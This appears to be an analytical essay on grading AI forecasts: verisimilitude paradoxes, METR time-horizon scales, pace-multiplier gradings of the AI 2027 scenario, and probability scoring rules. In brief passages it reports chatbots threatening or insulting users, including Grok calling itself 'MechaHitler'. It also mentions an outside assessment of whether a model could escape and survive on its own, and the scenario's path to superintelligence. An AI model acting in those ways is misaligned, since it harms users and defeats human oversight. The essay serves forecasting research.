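| First forecast | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Second forecast | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The definitions work equally well in either direction, so they don't make the old words more basic than the new ones. For example, weather is rainy if it is either hot and minnesotan or cold and not minnesotan.

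### Miller's reversal of numerical rankings

In "The Accuracy of Predictions" (1975), Miller extended the argument to numbers. AI forecasters describe growth in several interchangeable ways. A doubling time of 7 months, for example, is the same as growth of about 3.3-fold a year, as *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out. Suppose the true doubling time is 4 months, and two people forecast 6 months and 3 months. In months, the 3-month forecast is closer, with an error of 1 against 2. In yearly growth, the outcome is 8-fold and the forecasts are 4-fold and 16-fold, so the 6-month forecast is closer, with an error of 4 against 8. In doublings per year, the outcome is 3 and the forecasts are 2 and 4, so they tie.

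With two quantities, a ranking can reverse even when both forecasts err in the same direction. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, works through an example that Popper used. It has two quantities *x* and *y*, and defines two others from them:

$$p = y - 2x, \qquad q = 2y - 3x$$

Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can recover the original pair, because *x* = *q* − 2*p* and *y* = 2*q* − 3*p*.

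| | *x* | *y* | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Theory 2 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |

Theory 1 is closer on both *x* and *y*, and theory 2 is closer on both *p* and *q*. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, explains that this holds generally. For any two false theories about a pair of quantities, a change of quantities of this kind can reverse many of the comparisons between the theories. Miller concluded that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Popper knew of no general way round the problem and wrote that one was tempted to say physics was "tottering", but he thought there were solid reasons to believe it wasn't.

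The same thing can happen with quantities that forecasters use, not only with artificial-looking ones like *p* and *q*. Suppose the horizon is again 1 hour in January, 2 hours at the end of June and 4 hours at the end of December. Rosa and Ivan each predicted the June and December horizons, given here as doublings since January. "Change of pace" is the number of doublings in the second half of the year minus the number in the first.

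| | By June | By December | July to December | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rosa | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Ivan | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Rosa was closer at both dates but expected progress to nearly stop in July. Ivan overestimated both levels but got the second half's growth exactly right and was closer on the change of pace. The two columns on the left determine the two on the right, and vice versa, so either pair fully describes both forecasts.

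### Replies to Miller

Some philosophers who measure likeness to the truth, including Graham Oddie, have considered the reply that certain quantities are privileged. On this view, "hot" and "rainy" correspond to real features of the world and "minnesotan" doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if nobody knows which features are real, nobody can estimate how close a theory is to the truth. A possible answer is to identify the real features by their effects, since rain makes things wet and minnesotan weather has no effects of its own. Fitelson doubts that this helps when the quantities are truth-values written as 0 and 1, which have no obvious natural scale, but sees physical magnitudes such as velocity as a different case.

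Appealing to privilege might resolve the case of *p* and *q*, but it doesn't resolve the case of Rosa and Ivan. The level of AI capability and its rate of growth are both natural things to care about, and neither is obviously more real. The same is true of a rectangle's length and breadth compared with its area and perimeter, another of Miller's examples.

Tichý replied more radically by denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. If they don't, there is no single pair of forecasts to rank in two ways. That is hard to accept in the case of Rosa and Ivan, because anyone can work out Rosa's growth forecast by subtracting the June figure from the December one. It would be strange to say that the subtraction produced a different forecast.

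Eyre's own reply develops one that I. J. Good sketched in 1975. It measures each prediction's error against the uncertainty of the observation. An error of 0.1 is large if the instruments are accurate to 0.01 and trivial if they are accurate only to 1. Changing from *x* and *y* to *p* and *q* changes the uncertainties along with the predictions. If the measurement errors in *x* and *y* are independent and equally large, theory 2's squared distance from the observation is 7.3 times theory 1's, whichever pair of variables is used.

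So the ranking now depends on the measurement errors rather than on the description. If the errors were independent and equally large in *p* and *q* instead, theory 2 would win, and theory 1's squared distance would be 23 times as large. This still improves on Miller's position, because people can find out how large measurement errors are, but not which vocabulary is right. Eyre accepts that the ranking breaks down if predictions and observations are both exact, but thinks this never happens in science.

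The purpose of the comparison can also determine which scale to use. In *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, Eyre mentions a hungry traveller for whom an inn miles down the road is in practice closer than one just across a raging river. When one theory does better on some quantities and its rival on others, Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, calls the choice pragmatic, since it depends on what people will use the predictions for. Someone who wants to know what AI can do in December should prefer Rosa's forecast, and someone who will project the trend into the next year should prefer Ivan's. This approach gives up the idea that one forecast was simply closer to the truth, but a person choosing between forecasters doesn't need that idea.

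### Choosing a scale for AI trends

The usual argument for measuring error in doublings is that the doubling time is constant. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. If that trend continues, an error of one doubling equals the same amount of calendar time whether the forecast was 1 hour and the result 2, or the forecast was 8 hours and the result 16. A constant doubling time also makes it reasonable to divide the actual number of doublings by the predicted number, a ratio called the pace multiplier.

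But the rate has changed, as METR's three doubling times show. METR also found that Anthropic's models now improve almost twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index behind this finding covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the finding is right, an error of a given number of index points now equals about half as many months as before. This matters when comparing a forecast from 2021 with one from 2026, but makes little difference when comparing two forecasts of the same quantity for the same date.

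Some abilities may not suit a logarithmic scale. METR's November 2026 update included open-ended tasks, one of which required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A count of zero useful designs has no logarithm, so a grader would do better to ask when the first useful design will appear and measure errors in months.

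Another reason to choose a scale is that errors stay about the same size along it. METR's 95% interval for an early version of GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes around an estimate of 3.6, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes around 320. The second interval is almost a hundred times as wide in minutes, but each runs from about half the estimate to about double it. By Eyre's reasoning, that favours measuring in doublings. The pattern fails for longer horizons. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours around 12, extends almost twice as far up as down in doublings. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it was using in May 2026.

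A factor of two is a large uncertainty when ranking forecasts. Suppose the 4-hour outcome in the first example has an interval of 2 to 8 hours, and the error is normally distributed when measured in doublings. B was closer on that scale only if the true horizon is above 3.7 hours, so there is roughly a 40% chance that A was closer.

A forecaster's uncertainty range also suggests which scale they had in mind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The range extends 16 hours above the median and 9 below it, but in doublings the two distances are nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.68. Grading this forecast in hours would penalise a high surprise much more heavily than a low one that Cotra thought equally likely.

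Equal numbers of doublings may still not be equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who in 2023 expected a horizon of 3 minutes when the actual horizon was 30 made a smaller mistake about AI capability than the number of doublings suggests. Fithian's version also predicts held-out results better than METR's, which is a reason to trust its scale.

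The decision that a forecast informs can override all of this. Suppose a government office plans to have safeguards ready when it expects AI to reach a 4-hour horizon, and it projects from each forecast by assuming that the horizon doubles every six months. The safeguards arrive 6 months late with A's forecast and 4.8 months early with B's. B's forecast was better if a month without protection is worse than a month of needless readiness. A's was better only if a month of needless readiness is at least 25% worse than a month without protection. Now suppose a company gives AI every task up to the predicted horizon. With B's forecast, it hands over tasks of 4 to 7 hours, most of which AI will fail, while with A's it merely keeps paying people for work that AI could have done.

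Scoring rules that give a probability forecast credit for near misses also need a measure of distance, so using them involves the same choice of scale. The grader should choose the scale before the outcome is known, because a grader who waits can decide whether A or B wins whenever the outcome falls between 3.7 and 4.5 hours.

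## Grading a scenario by its pace: AI 2027

A written scenario makes dozens of claims on different scales, so a grader can't measure a single distance between it and the outcome. Many readers go by their overall impression instead. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said it could pass for a slightly muddled history of the next four years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted a numerical grade for its successor, AI 2027.

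*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models (Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on) take over coding around the start of 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors grade it by treating real events as the same story moving at a different speed, and estimating that speed.

### How the method works

Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo describe four steps in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

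1. Write down a specific course of events, with dates and numbers.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether the world is roughly following that course or has left it. If it is following, estimate how fast it is moving compared with the story.
4. Stretch or shrink the rest of the timeline to match.

The speed in step 3 is the pace multiplier, *m*. For a single quantity it is

$$m = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{start}}{\text{predicted} - \text{start}}$$

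so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Step 4 turns a date in the story into a date in the world. If *T*₀ is the publication date,

$$T_{world} = T_0 + \frac{T_{story} - T_0}{m}$$

In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. If *m* is 0.65, it starts at 32 months and ends at 51, so it runs from December 2027 to June 2029.

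The arithmetic still produces a number if events have departed from the scenario, but that number is meaningless. Whether the result is meaningful depends on the check in step 3, for which there is no formula.

### One benchmark, many multipliers

AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The score therefore rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, which is 0.19 times the predicted pace.

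A grader could measure time instead of points. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario allowed five months to reach 85%. In the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), someone who tracks the scenario's predictions estimated that AI reached 85% ten to twelve months after the target date. That makes 15 to 17 months in total, which gives a multiplier of about 0.3. The two methods would agree if scores rose steadily, but scores jump whenever a company releases a better model.

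The choice of scores matters even more, because the predicted rise was small and a difference of a few points in the starting score changes its size a lot. Commenters in the same discussion cited scores from the benchmark's official leaderboard, where every model gets a similar setup, and from companies' tests with many parallel attempts at each problem.

| What the grader counts | Calculation | Multiplier |
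|---|---|---|
| Points by the deadline, authors' figures | 2.5 ÷ 13 | 0.19 |
| Points by the deadline, official leaderboard | (75 − 65.4) ÷ (85 − 65.4) | 0.49 |
| Points by the deadline, parallel attempts | (80 − 70.3) ÷ (85 − 70.3) | 0.66 |
| Points per month up to the end of 2025 | (8.9 ÷ 9) ÷ (13 ÷ 5) | 0.38 |
| Months needed to reach 85% | 5 ÷ 15 to 5 ÷ 17 | 0.29–0.33 |

*Checking in on AI-2027* itself graded the scenario more favorably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with parallel attempts at the end of September, and the post concluded that the scenario's August predictions had come true late by "weeks, not months". But a one-month delay is large when the whole forecast covers four or five months. Different commenters estimated that progress was 25%, 33% or more than 60% slower than predicted.

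"Slower" also had two meanings in that discussion. One commenter calculated that scores had risen by 2 points a month instead of 3, which is 33% slower, or a multiplier of 0.67. The post's author, considering what would happen if progress were 33% slower, lengthened 21 months by a third to 28, which moves a date of January 2027 to August. Dividing 21 by 0.67 gives 31.5 months, which moves the date to November.

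### The February 2026 grading

The AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%, counting evidence up to the end of 2025. It reached that figure by grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the choice of means or medians. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Those choices move the takeoff by almost a year:

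| Multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The two averages differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If those seven had averaged 1, the other eight would have averaged 0.53. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to weight by category because they are most uncertain about how capable a model a given amount of computation will produce, and they can observe capability directly. That is a good reason not to let computing power make up nearly half the grade.

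But weighting by category can give one shaky estimate as much influence as seven better ones. The group comments on five areas: SWE-bench, time horizons, company finances, computing power and the speedup of AI research. If each area were a category with equal weight, leaving out the research speedup, which scored 0.17, would raise the average from 0.65 to 0.77.

The result for time horizons depends on which trajectory counts as the scenario's prediction. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. But the graph the authors originally shared contained an error and showed a faster trajectory, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times that pace. The authors say a forecast from their newer model would have scored in between.

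As with an outdated starting figure, the choice depends on whether the grader is judging the authors' reasoning (1.04) or what they published (0.66). The problem will get worse for later dates. For the end of 2026, the old model's trajectory gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. A trajectory that the authors built by hand in the newer model, also to match the scenario's speed, gives about a year, which is around four doublings longer.

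AI 2027's predictions about company finances had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion at publication to $500 billion in October 2025, but the scenario had it reaching that level in June. Computing power looked mostly on schedule, though the authors doubted that any company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, which was released in February 2025. They were very unsure about this because companies disclose so little.

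### Why the research speedup scored 17%

The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure hid the most important result, which was how much AI was speeding up AI research. The scenario depends on this speedup, and by its authors' own estimate it was at only 17% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts argued that the overall figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are less directly related to what AI can do in the real world.

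Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of this miss came from overestimating the speedup at the start of 2025. After they published the scenario, METR reported a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed AI tools, and they then lowered their estimate for that date. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start, so compared with that original estimate, there seemed to have been almost no progress.

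As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI 2027 estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.20 in April 2025 and predicted a factor of 1.32 by December. Later evidence suggests that the true figures were 1.10 and 1.22. The speedup grew by 0.12, exactly as predicted. But measured from the original estimate of 1.20, it grew by only 0.02, so the multiplier is 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.17.

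The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If progress were at 17% of the predicted pace, the 21 months to the start of the takeoff would become more than ten years. If the line had the right slope but started too low, everything would be delayed by the roughly seven and a half months the speedup takes to grow by the missing 0.10, and a pace multiplier can't represent a constant delay.

The authors' explanation seems right about the growth rate, but it doesn't remove the error. They overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers, and whether AI can take over research depends on the level as well as the growth rate. They also graded themselves more harshly than they needed to. In comments to the AI Futures Project's readers, Kokotajlo called the grade "arguably" unfair, using the qualifier twice.

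Lifland's reply to Second Thoughts added some confusion by saying progress was 17% *slower* than predicted, which would be a multiplier of 0.83. He describes the calculation as comparing a recent estimate with the unrevised one for April 2025, which fits a multiplier of 0.17 much better.

The blog had also put company revenue at 80% of the prediction, but Lifland pointed out that this was the average of revenue and valuation. Valuation had scored 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%. By the time of the exchange, in spring 2026, revenue was further ahead, and Lifland thought valuation was about on trend, judging partly by private share trading and reports of planned funding rounds. A reader who counted only official valuations disagreed.

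Second Thoughts corrected the post but kept part of the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of around $60 billion, which is enormous for a young technology but less than we would expect if AI were as useful as its benchmark scores suggest. Revenue can therefore be ahead of the scenario while the practical abilities the scenario depends on are behind it.

### The August 2026 regrading

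In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It calculated that at 75%, companies would be able to automate coding by mid-2027.

The group had also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it left out a prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. In February it had compared a single estimate of the research speedup with the scenario's figures for both public and internal AI systems, but now it made a separate estimate for each. The speedup still scored low, for the same reason as before.

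So the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't by itself mean that AI progress had accelerated. Dropping the mid-2025 benchmarks removed SWE-bench's 0.19, which had pulled the average down, though dropping computing predictions that were mostly on schedule may have lowered it. If the two gradings were comparable, they would imply quite a large acceleration. Nine months at 65% cover 5.9 months of the story, and sixteen and a half months at 75% cover 12.4, so the world would have covered 6.5 months of the story in the last seven and a half, a pace of 87%.

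Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, since a target missed the previous summer adds little to the estimate. But any judgment of the forecasters should include their past misses. A published grade should give figures both with and without the old predictions.

The biggest miss in August was on how much the public cares about AI. The survey the group had chosen as its measure showed no increase. The authors thought AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. They may well have, but authors who replace measures only when the results are bad will gradually improve their own grades.

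Some of the scenario's events had not happened. In its mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority, but the group saw no sign of this. The scenario's claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind was more accurate, since one composite of benchmarks showed a gap of about four months. No single speed describes both results, because a government decision that hasn't been made can't be scored as 75% complete.

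### Gradings by outsiders

The most systematic outside check is the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the authors. AI agents collect evidence on 53 predictions, and the tracker's author approves every change of status. In April 2026 the count was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
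| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, which the tracker's author considers broadly in line with the 65% from February. Any similarity is coincidental, because the 65% measures speed rather than a share of predictions. The 51% also depends on what counts as a graded prediction. Leaving out the nine that nobody can test yet raises it to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones too raises it to 87%. The tracker also isn't fully independent, since it uses the AI Futures Project's gradings as one of its reference points.

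The *AI 2027 Tracker* disagrees with *AI 2027* mainly about the order of events. Most of the predicted capabilities arrived later than in the story, but several security and government developments came earlier. The clearest example of an early development is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The *Tracker* matches this model to Agent-2, which appears in early 2027 in the story, and concludes that it came about a year early.

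FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches the same event to a different passage. In the story's chapter on late 2025, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, which is how Anthropic explained Mythos Preview's abilities. On that reading, the prediction came true a few months late. FutureSearch also compares Mythos Preview with Agent-2, but only on whether it could escape and survive by itself, and judges that it hasn't reached that level. Because the event fits two passages set more than a year apart, it is weak evidence about pace.

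FutureSearch's assessment is interesting because its forecasters helped write the scenario's original timelines forecast and were the most conservative of the group. They now find many of the scenario's parallels with real events unnerving, and they have moved their own date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. But some of the parallels are loose. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety, whereas in reality the US government designated a whole company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. FutureSearch admits that it has no way to measure how many of a story's details were right, or how close they came.

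### Claims without numbers

The authors judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. That assessment is much more favorable than the 65% figure, and harder to check.

Part of it comes from claims that were already true in April 2025. A long passage describes how OpenBrain trains a model to predict internet text, then follow instructions, then obey a written list of principles. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies were already doing this and that the prediction was easy. A forecast of "no change" would also have been right, so the passage should not count in a ranking. A grader could score only the sentences on which the scenario and a no-change forecast disagree.

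Other claims were too vague to be proven wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain updates its models "frequently". One reader of the AI Futures Project's grading took this to mean retraining every day or week, and would have given it a B or B-minus. Kokotajlo replied that continual learning of that kind comes only in early 2027 in the story, so nobody should expect it by the end of 2025. That is a fair reading of the text, but it leaves "frequently" undefined.

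Another reader objected to the verdict that AI's usefulness for making bioweapons was on track. The verdict relied on stricter safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for them, and a company's precaution is weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability. Readers also noticed that Agent-1 seemed to need an 80% time horizon of more than a week on the scenario's graph. They asked how predictions about such a model could be mostly correct when no comparable model existed.

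The grading does record some misses. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the authors estimated the real gap at zero to two months. The scenario also predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted their users, would not happen again. But in 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote limited the prediction to behaviour that users didn't provoke, and users had provoked some of Grok's behaviour, so the authors couldn't decide whether it counted.

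Claims about alignment (whether a model has the goals its makers intended) are even harder to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain's own researchers are unsure whether their model is aligned. That is probably accurate, but it would be accurate in almost any year.

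### Can one speed describe an accelerating story?

Dividing actual by predicted progress gives the right speed only if the scenario progresses at a steady rate. Suppose its progress after *t* months is proportional to *t*², and the world follows the same course at 65% of the speed. The world will then have made 0.65², or 42%, of the predicted progress. A grader who finds 65% of the predicted progress should therefore infer a speed of √0.65, or 81%, which moves the start of the takeoff from 32 months after publication to 26. The grader can avoid this problem by looking up when the scenario reached the world's present level, which is another reason to measure progress in time rather than points.

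The larger doubt is whether early progress is evidence about the later part of the scenario. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and another of a sudden leap, and argued that the first doesn't imply the second. The blog's author similarly thought that, until AI becomes very capable, people who expect an explosion make much the same predictions as people who don't. Lifland disagreed and expected plenty of evidence before then, though it would take care to interpret. The research speedup is the best candidate for such evidence because the leap depends on it, but it is also the quantity that people measure worst.

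In February the authors went beyond simple stretching. They expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, and adjusting for this with their own model moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They didn't fully accept this result, because it implied a two-year takeoff and Kokotajlo's median was about one year. By November the AI Futures Project had published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, still put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50%.

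Some of the authors also expected a multiplier below 1. One of them, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, placed the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Lifland says in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* that the scenario was faster than the authors' medians but close to most of their modes, the years they thought most likely.

Commenters there explained that a story made of likely steps tends to move too fast because a step can finish very late but only a little early. Suppose a milestone needs five steps, each most likely to take two months but taking three on average. A story that gives every step its most likely length reaches the milestone in ten months, while the average wait is fifteen. Even someone whose beliefs were exactly right would, writing this way, produce a story that comes true, on average, at two-thirds of its stated pace. Lifland replied that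 the authors hadn't mechanically picked the most likely event each time and had tried to keep the whole scenario plausible, which should reduce the effect.

Grading their own work doesn't seem to have made the authors lenient overall. They published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction, and outsiders who gave a single overall score mostly scored the scenario higher than they did. One reader estimated 75–80% from impression, and another got 70% by asking GPT-5.4 Pro in March. The greater risk of bias is in the many small decisions about starting figures, categories and which predictions to retire, most of which the authors made after seeing the outcomes.

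The multiplier also can't rank the scenario without a rival. If someone had published the same story at half the speed, progress at 65% of the original's pace would have been 1.3 times the slower version's pace, so the slower version would have been closer. *Checking in on AI-2027* mentions wanting a slower scenario like this for comparison but not knowing of one. The nearest substitute is the AI Digest survey, whose respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench. The scenario did much better than the survey on revenue. Its figure for OpenAI was only about 10% too low, but it was written a few months after the survey and, unlike the survey, didn't start from an outdated figure.

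## Scoring probability forecasts, and why the rules disagree

A pace multiplier treats a scenario as a single course of events, regardless of how likely its authors thought it was. Many other forecasters state probabilities. Grading those requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probabilities and the outcome into a number. The number is usually a penalty, so lower is better.

### Rewarding honesty

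Forecasters can lower their expected penalty by exaggerating if the penalty on a yes/no question is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If they say 100% instead, they expect a penalty of only 0.3.

Squaring the gap solves the problem. The result is the Brier score:

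$$S(f, y) = (f - y)^2$$

Here *f* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome. If the forecaster's real belief is *p*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on *f*, and the squared term is zero only when *f* = *p*. Stating the real belief therefore gives the lowest expected penalty. In the example, a forecast of 70% now has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30.

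A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can minimize their expected penalty by reporting their real beliefs, and strictly proper if any other report would raise it. There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) notes that researchers have written far more about what these rules look like than about which to use.

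### The main rules

The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability given to what happened:

$$S = -\ln p_{outcome}$$

With natural logarithms, the log score's penalty is 0.69 for a forecaster who gave the outcome 50%, 2.3 for one who gave it 10%, and infinite for one who ruled it out. The difference between two forecasters' penalties depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster who leads by one point, or one bit, gave the outcome twice as much probability as the other. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, thinks graders should always include the log score, partly because it is so easy to interpret.

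The Brier score also works for questions with several possible answers. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability given to answer *i*, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, the penalty is

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{i} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right to 2 for one who was certain and wrong. Unlike the log score, it depends on how the forecaster divided probability among the wrong answers. Spreading that probability evenly gives a lower, and therefore better, score than putting it all on one of them.

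The ranked probability score (RPS) is for answers that have a natural order, such as ranges of a benchmark score. With *r* ranges, or bins, it is

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{i=1}^{r-1} \left( \sum_{j=1}^{i} (p_j - o_j) \right)^2$$

The inner sum is the difference between the probability given to bin *i* or lower and the outcome, coded as 1 if it fell in that range and 0 if it didn't. The RPS therefore treats the forecast as a series of yes/no forecasts, one for each boundary between bins, and adds up their Brier scores.

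The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same without bins, treating every possible value as a boundary:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left( F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\} \right)^2 dx$$

*F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gave to a value of *x* or less, and the other term is 1 if the outcome *y* was *x* or less and 0 otherwise. The penalty is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a point forecast it is the size of the error. Petra, the invented forecaster, expected a horizon of 8 hours and Colin expected 11, but the outcome was 16. Petra beat Colin on the log score, but Colin wins on the CRPS, measured in doublings, with a penalty of about 0.45 against Petra's 0.6.

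Some forecasters publish only a few percentiles. The quantile score grades one of them. If *x* is the forecast for the value that the outcome has a probability α of staying below, the penalty is

$$S(x,y) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(x-y) & \text{if } y < x \\ \alpha(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x \end{cases}$$

Ajeya Cotra's 80th percentile for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was about 40 hours. The penalty would be 0.8 × 10 = 8 points for an outcome of 50 hours and 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for an outcome of 30 hours. Forecasters expect the outcome to exceed their 80th percentile only one time in five, so the rule penalizes each hour above it four times as much as each hour below. With any other ratio, they could improve their expected score by reporting a different number.

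### One outcome, two winners

Suppose Ada and Ben each assign probabilities to three bins for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The outcome is more than 16 hours.

| | Under 4 hours | 4 to 16 hours | Over 16 hours | Log score | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 0.725 |

Both forecasts were badly wrong. Ada wins on the log score because Ada gave the right bin 20% and Ben gave it 15%. Ada also wins on the Brier score, with a penalty of 0.70² + 0.10² + 0.80² = 1.14 against Ben's 0.05² + 0.80² + 0.85² = 1.365.

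Ben wins on the RPS, which here adds the squared errors on two yes/no questions. Ada had given a 30% chance that the horizon would pass 4 hours and a 20% chance that it would pass 16 hours, while Ben had given 95% and 15%. The horizon passed both, so Ben did much better than Ada on the 4-hour question and slightly worse on the 16-hour one. The penalties are 0.70² + 0.80² = 1.13 for Ada and 0.05² + 0.85² = 0.725 for Ben.

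If Ben had swapped his first two probabilities, putting 80% on the lowest bin and 5% on the middle one, his log and Brier scores would have stayed the same. But his RPS would have risen to 1.36, and Ada would have won on all three rules. The rules disagree only because the RPS takes the order of the bins into account.

### Do near misses deserve credit?

Statisticians have argued about this for half a century, recently over football. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, reviews the dispute. Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton argued in 2012 that a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win, so when the home side wins, a forecaster deserves more credit for probability on the draw. They illustrated this with five invented matches. In the most contentious one, the home side wins:

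| | Home win | Draw | Away win | Log score | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.195 |
| Forecast 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.200 |

Constantinou and Fenton preferred forecast 1, although it gave the actual result less probability. One of their reasons was that a gambler might only want to bet against an away win, and forecast 1 gave that bet a 90% chance of success, while the other forecast gave it 80%.

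Wheatcroft's main reply is that a single result can't show which forecast was better. Another of the five matches compares a forecast that is certain of a home win with one that gives it 90% and a draw 10%. The home side wins, and Constantinou and Fenton rate the certain forecast higher. But if the true chances were 90% and 10%, the second forecast was perfect, and a forecaster who keeps claiming certainty will eventually see a draw they had called impossible. Using simulated matches, Wheatcroft found that the log score picked out perfect forecasts from a set of candidates faster than the Brier score or the RPS did.

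That test is less relevant to AI, where the task is to rank forecasts that are all imperfect. There is also some evidence in favor of the RPS. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) describes a comparison of UK inflation forecasts in which the RPS separated individual forecasters better than a Brier-type score did. The researchers who made the comparison attributed this to the RPS's sensitivity to distance.

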